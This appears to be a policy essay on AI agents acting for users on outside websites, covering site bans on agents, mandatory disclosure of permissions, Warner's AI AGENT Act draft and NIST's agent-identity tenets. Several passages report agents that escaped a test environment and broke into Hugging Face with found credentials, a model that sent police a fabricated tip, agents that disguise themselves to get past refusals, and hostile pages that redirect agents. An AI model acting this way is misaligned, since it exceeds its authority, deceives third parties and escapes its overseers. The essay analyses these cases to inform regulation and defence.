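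The hotel is limited in the same way. It can refuse to let agents prepay, but it can't make the traveller's agent join its loyalty club, because she never allowed that. If the hotel makes membership a condition of booking, the agent has to ask her or go elsewhere. The hotel also can't use a notice to take back what it already owes her. If she has booked a room with free cancellation and the hotel then bans cancellations by agents, she might have to cancel the booking herself, but she should still get her money back.

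Some bans on agents are hard to defend. Someone who can't see well may rely on an agent to operate web pages, and a rule against all agents shuts her out of a shop that is open to everyone else. A large shop may also ban other companies' agents to protect its own, as Perplexity accuses Amazon of doing. These are better reasons for lawmakers or courts to limit what sites may forbid than for an agent to decide by itself that a rule doesn't count, since the agent may have misread the rule and the site's owner has no chance to respond.

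When a site refuses an agent, the agent should at least tell the traveller. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, she may be the one who has broken the site's terms, and the site may close her account. If the agent changes its name and continues, it exposes her to that risk without asking her.

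## Whether agents should have to show their permissions, and who should run the system

A site can ask agents to show whom they act for and what they may do, but an agent that expects a refusal has good reason to pass as a person. Lawmakers could make disclosure compulsory. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Third parties bear risks from agents that they can't see.
2. Agents won't disclose voluntarily, because sites can block the ones that do.
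3. Checking permissions is cheap if everyone uses the same system.
4. The law should therefore require agents to show their permissions.

### Risks that outsiders can't see

Between July and October 2026, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half of these affected an outside party, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder. Nobody noticed for 72 days that an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach. These cases show that an outsider can deal with an agent for months without knowing it, but they don't show how often customers' agents misbehave, because they come from the companies' own tests.

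Most dealings carry far less risk. When an agent reads the hotel's prices, the hotel spends a fraction of a cent on server time, and demanding a signed permission would cost both sides more than it saved.

The agents that do the most harm are also the least likely to comply with a disclosure law. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack. They had found working Hugging Face credentials, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Credentials that work only with a particular agent's key would have made the attack harder, but Hugging Face could adopt that security measure without a disclosure law. Nobody had permitted the attack, so the agents had no permission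 for it that they could have disclosed.

A duty to show permissions could still help against agents that ignore it, because an agent that shows no permission would be more likely to be dishonest. Suppose a hotel gets visits from 2,000 agents, 20 of which are dishonest and never show a permission. If only a tenth of the honest agents show one, 1,802 agents show none, and about 1% of those are dishonest. If a law raises disclosure among honest agents to 95%, only 119 agents show none, and about one in six of those is dishonest.

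But the other 98,000 visits come from people, who have no agent permissions to show. Unless the hotel can tell people from agents, it still has to look for 20 dishonest agents among 98,119 visitors who show no permissions. It could make people prove they are human, but that would burden everyone who uses the site, including those who have never used an agent.

### Why agents stay silent

Perplexity refused to label its agent for Amazon, which supports the claim that agents won't disclose voluntarily. But agents identify themselves when they gain something by it. For example, a provider that registers with Visa can get its agents onto payment pages that might otherwise block them.

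Riedl and Desai hope that good practice will make strict regulation unnecessary. They expect courts to treat companies more leniently if they train their agents to disclose whom they act for. They cite eBay as a precedent, which spent almost $20 million a year policing its site and won a lawsuit Tiffany brought over counterfeit goods. This incentive works only if somebody can sue, and a hotel that never learns an agent was involved is unlikely to sue the agent's provider.

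A duty to disclose would also make agents easier to block, because every law-abiding agent would carry a label. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in the US Senate in July, would address this by requiring large platforms to let agents in. The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), would require a platform with more than 50 million US customers to offer users' agents an interface on fair terms. An agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

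The platform could turn away an agent if its provider hadn't registered, if it repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if its user had withdrawn consent. The platform could also set security standards, but if it refused an agent under them, it would have to give its reasons to the provider and the FTC. The draft provisionally gives the provider 14 days to fix the problem, and the provider could appeal to the FTC.

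PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* cites an analysis that compares the bill with the Carterfone decision of 1968, in which US regulators forced phone companies to let customers connect their own devices. AT&T then made customers rent a protective device from it, supposedly to keep their equipment from damaging the network. Regulators later replaced that requirement with a public registration scheme. This history suggests that platforms may use security standards to keep rivals out, so the appeal process matters at least as much as the right to connect.

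The bill has two gaps. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does. Such an agent could keep avoiding the official entrance. An independent hotel has far fewer than 50 million customers, so it could go on refusing every agent, labelled or not.

### What one system would cost

With a shared system, the hotel would need to set up its software only once, and each check would then cost very little. The agent's provider would have other costs, such as certification and record-keeping, many of them fixed regardless of how many customers it has. If these fixed costs came to $200,000 a year, a provider with a million customers would pay 20 cents per customer, while one with a thousand would pay $200.

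Under Warner's draft, the FTC could reduce this burden by letting providers register with a declaration that they comply. But the draft also counts a person who runs an agent for her own use as a provider. If the traveller wrote her own booking agent, she would have to register with the FTC before using it on a large platform.

The other main drawback is the loss of privacy. CyberScoop reports that Warner's draft would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity. If only the provider holds that link, the hotel can get help in a dispute without learning the traveller's name. If her agent has to show the link to every site, each site can record her visits, and so can any company that checks permissions for all of them. The cryptographic methods described earlier would prevent much of this tracking, but a law would have to require them, because most site owners would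 rather have the data.

Disclosure could also affect prices, because it gives sellers a new way to sort their customers. Suppose the hotel recognises a provider whose customers pay $200 a month for their agents. It may guess that the traveller is well off and quote $590 for the $540 room. A proof that hides her $600 ceiling doesn't prevent this, because the hotel can guess from the provider's name alone. The hotel might instead quote agents a lower price, since they compare more hotels, and charge more to people who book by hand. Both of these effects are predictions.

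### Does a third party need to know that an agent is acting?

A lighter duty would require an agent only to disclose that it is an AI. Riedl and Desai's account of agency law suggests that this is often the wrong thing to require, because sellers care about who the principal is. When the traveller's agent prepays with a valid card, the hotel gets paid whether she or her software filled in the form.

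The problem is greater when an agent makes promises before anyone pays. Riedl and Desai warn that a dishonest principal could tell an agent to hide or lie about whom it represents, agree to risky deals, and back out of those that go badly. If the agent negotiates a rate for forty conference rooms, the hotel may spend a week turning away other groups before it learns that nobody will honour the offer. The hotel needed to know that a principal existed and had authorised the offer, and knowing that it was talking to an AI wouldn't have helped much.

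Sometimes it does matter that an agent is acting rather than a person. A receptionist who knows that a caller is software can ask for written confirmation instead of relying on its answers, and needn't spend time sympathising about a delayed flight. A hotel's security staff may also want to know, because an agent can follow instructions hidden in a web page.

Lawmakers could instead limit the duty to high-stakes actions, which would exempt price comparisons. A list of actions that commit money, reserve scarce goods or disclose personal data would work better than a dollar threshold. An agent could avoid a threshold by splitting a $900 payment into two of $450, and a threshold would also miss harmful actions that are free, such as holding twenty rooms or disclosing a passport number.

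A duty to disclose on request would let each business decide when it needs to know. But asking takes a website almost no effort, so many would ask every visitor to disclose everything, much as they ask for consent to cookies. And a receptionist who doesn't suspect she is talking to software wouldn't think to ask.

Combining parts of these duties avoids most of the problems. The rules could require an agent to tell people that it is an AI without being asked and, for actions on the list, to prove on request that a principal had authorised that particular action. The hotel would then be entitled to proof that $540 is within the traveller's limit, but not to her name or the limit itself.

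### What the law covers now

Existing disclosure laws mostly cover whether a system is an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty applies if the traveller's agent phones the hotel's receptionist, but probably not if it sends a booking request to the hotel's software, because the agent isn't interacting with a person. In both cases, Article 50 doesn't require the agent to disclose whom it acts for or how much it may spend.

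Two American states have narrower rules. California bans using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Utah requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to say so when a consumer clearly asks. Utah's rule protects a customer dealing with a company's chatbot, but not a company contacted by a customer's agent.

Warner's bill would come closer to covering permissions. According to a one-page summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), agents will make clear to other sites that they have valid authorisation. The June draft does not include this in its list of agents' duties. It would instead require the FTC to write rules that make access requests verifiable, and NIST to find or develop standards for credentials that users can limit and withdraw. A platform might therefore learn only that the traveller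 had appointed the agent, unless those standards also put her $600 limit in the credential.

The draft does include a modified version of her ban on sub-agents. An agent couldn't pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user had expressly allowed it, and the second agent would then have the same duties as the first.

The bill is before a Senate committee. As introduced, it doesn't settle when an agent can bind its user or who bears the loss if the agent exceeds its authority. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of an agent that is asked to "book a good hotel in New York" and books a much more expensive room than the user expected. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* points out that the bill's technical prerequisites don't yet exist.

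In May, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published a guide that tells organisations to give agents only the access they need and to treat each agent's identity as a central part of security, according to Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*. Zuplo, a software company, adds that this guidance doesn't bind most teams. It cites a survey by another vendor, Kiteworks, which found that 63% of organisations couldn't enforce purpose limits on their agents. If that figure is roughly right, many organisations could comply with a duty to show their agents' limits even though their systems don't enforce them.

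### NIST's ten design tenets

NIST's most detailed advice is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's summary of the ten tenets, every agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for, and others should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and a person should step in when the stakes are higher.

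The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, so software outside the model would enforce the traveller's $600 limit. The system would record any attempt to exceed it in a log that the agent can't alter. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", which means training a model to behave well doesn't replace these controls.

NIST intends the tenets to work together. To stop a confused deputy, for example, a system needs to record who delegated what, limit each agent's access, separate the rules from the agent's own decisions, and decide access the same way every time. If a company gives its agent a separate identity but lets it access every guest's booking, a hostile page can still make the agent cancel the wrong booking, though the company will know afterwards which agent did it.

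NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. At a conference this autumn, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said the agency was still looking for baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing delegation. He also warned against exhausting users with requests for consent. Biometric Update concluded from his talk that the field still has to work out what evidence to require and when. Legislators writing a disclosure law would have to answer the same question, and if they acted now, they would have to do so before engineers had settled it.

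The tenets guide people who build these systems and don't require an agent to show a hotel anything. They are part of a NIST project that is still accepting comments on a rolling basis, according to its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies have had to use for AI since a September executive order.) FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September NIST outlined a demonstration in software development. Demonstrations for consumers should follow, and the project will end with a practice guide that includes working examples.

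### Who could issue, register and check permissions

Several kinds of organisation could run a shared system, and each could shut out different people:

| Who runs it | What it can check well | Whom it could shut out |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Which customer started the agent | Customers it has banned, even from shops that would serve them |
| Payment network | Whether somebody will pay | Agents it hasn't approved, and people without a card |
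| Web infrastructure firm | Whether an agent's signature and behaviour match | Any agent, at every site that keeps the firm's default settings |
| Government | Whether a provider has registered and met its legal duties | Providers it removes from the register |
| Open system with no central register | Whether a permission leads back to an issuer the hotel trusts | Agents whose issuer the hotel doesn't know |

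AI providers know the most about their agents but have an interest in vouching for them. Payment networks can compensate the hotel if something goes wrong, which makes them the most useful for a prepaid room but less useful when an agent is only holding a room or changing a guest's details. A firm such as Cloudflare could protect thousands of small sites that have no engineers, but many of those sites would never change its settings, so Cloudflare would in effect be choosing for them.

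A government register would at least have public rules. Under Warner's draft, the FTC could remove a provider that broke its duties, though platforms could still admit that provider's agents. The FTC could also recognise independent bodies to certify providers, but not a body that got most of its revenue from any single provider or platform. A certifier that got a quarter of its revenue from each of four large platforms would qualify, although it would have good reason to please all four.

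Open systems try to do without a gatekeeper. But with Biscuit, UCAN and the signed chains of delegation that the Cloud Security Alliance describes, the hotel still has to decide whose first signature to accept. Many services use a manually maintained list of approved keys. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) argues that such lists can't work for agents that move between many organisations.

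The group's alternative is a federation. The hotel picks a trust anchor, an organisation whose judgement it accepts, such as a travel industry association. The association signs a statement that lists a bank's keys and the kinds of permission the bank may issue, and the bank signs the traveller's permission. The hotel's software follows the signatures from the permission up to the association and refuses the request if any of them fails. The hotel never has to approve the bank directly, and if the bank replaces its keys, the software can find the new ones automatically.

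The OpenID Foundation expects large organisations to run their own anchors and small ones to rely on somebody else's. If most small hotels relied on the same association's anchor, the association would become a gatekeeper after all. A hotel could switch to another anchor more easily than it could leave Visa, since other anchors would use the same format, but the traveller couldn't make the hotel switch.

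Practical evidence would help. SpruceID, a digital credentials company, has asked NIST to compare OAuth-based delegation with credentials that contain their own permissions, measuring security, running costs and how well each scales.

### The FIDO working groups

Industry groups are already writing standards that such systems may use. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on how users delegate actions to agents. Its chairs are from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs are from Amazon, Google and Okta, which sells login systems. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair a separate payments group, which is developing AP2 and Verifiable Intent. These companies lead the work, but other members also have a say.

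The leaders' interests conflict. OpenAI wants its agents to have access to online shops, while Amazon has gone to court to keep an agent out of its own. Visa and Mastercard compete for the same payments. If a standard openly favoured one of these companies, another would resist it. But they have less reason to resist requirements that only newcomers would find expensive, such as certification. The dozen board members quoted in support of the plan are mostly payment and login-security companies, and none is a consumer organisation or a hotel.

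Google has an unusually strong position. It supplied AP2, helped develop Verifiable Intent, and has a chair and a vice-chair in the delegation group, while also selling its own agents. This doesn't show that Google has used its position unfairly, and because it contributed AP2, other companies can now change the protocol. Still, anyone who wants a different design has to persuade groups that started with Google's and Mastercard's designs.

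The FIDO Alliance writes specifications and certifies products, but it can't block the traveller's agent from a website. Other companies decide what to do with an agent that doesn't meet the specifications. If the payments group required every permission to start with a bank, for example, Visa could refuse agents whose users have no bank account, and a shop could refuse them because Visa did. The traveller would have trouble finding out who had made the decision.

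Warner's draft would require only large platforms that serve consumers to give rejected providers reasons and an appeal. It would probably not cover Cloudflare, whose customers are mostly websites. A small developer whose agent Cloudflare blocks by default would have to ask each site to change its settings.
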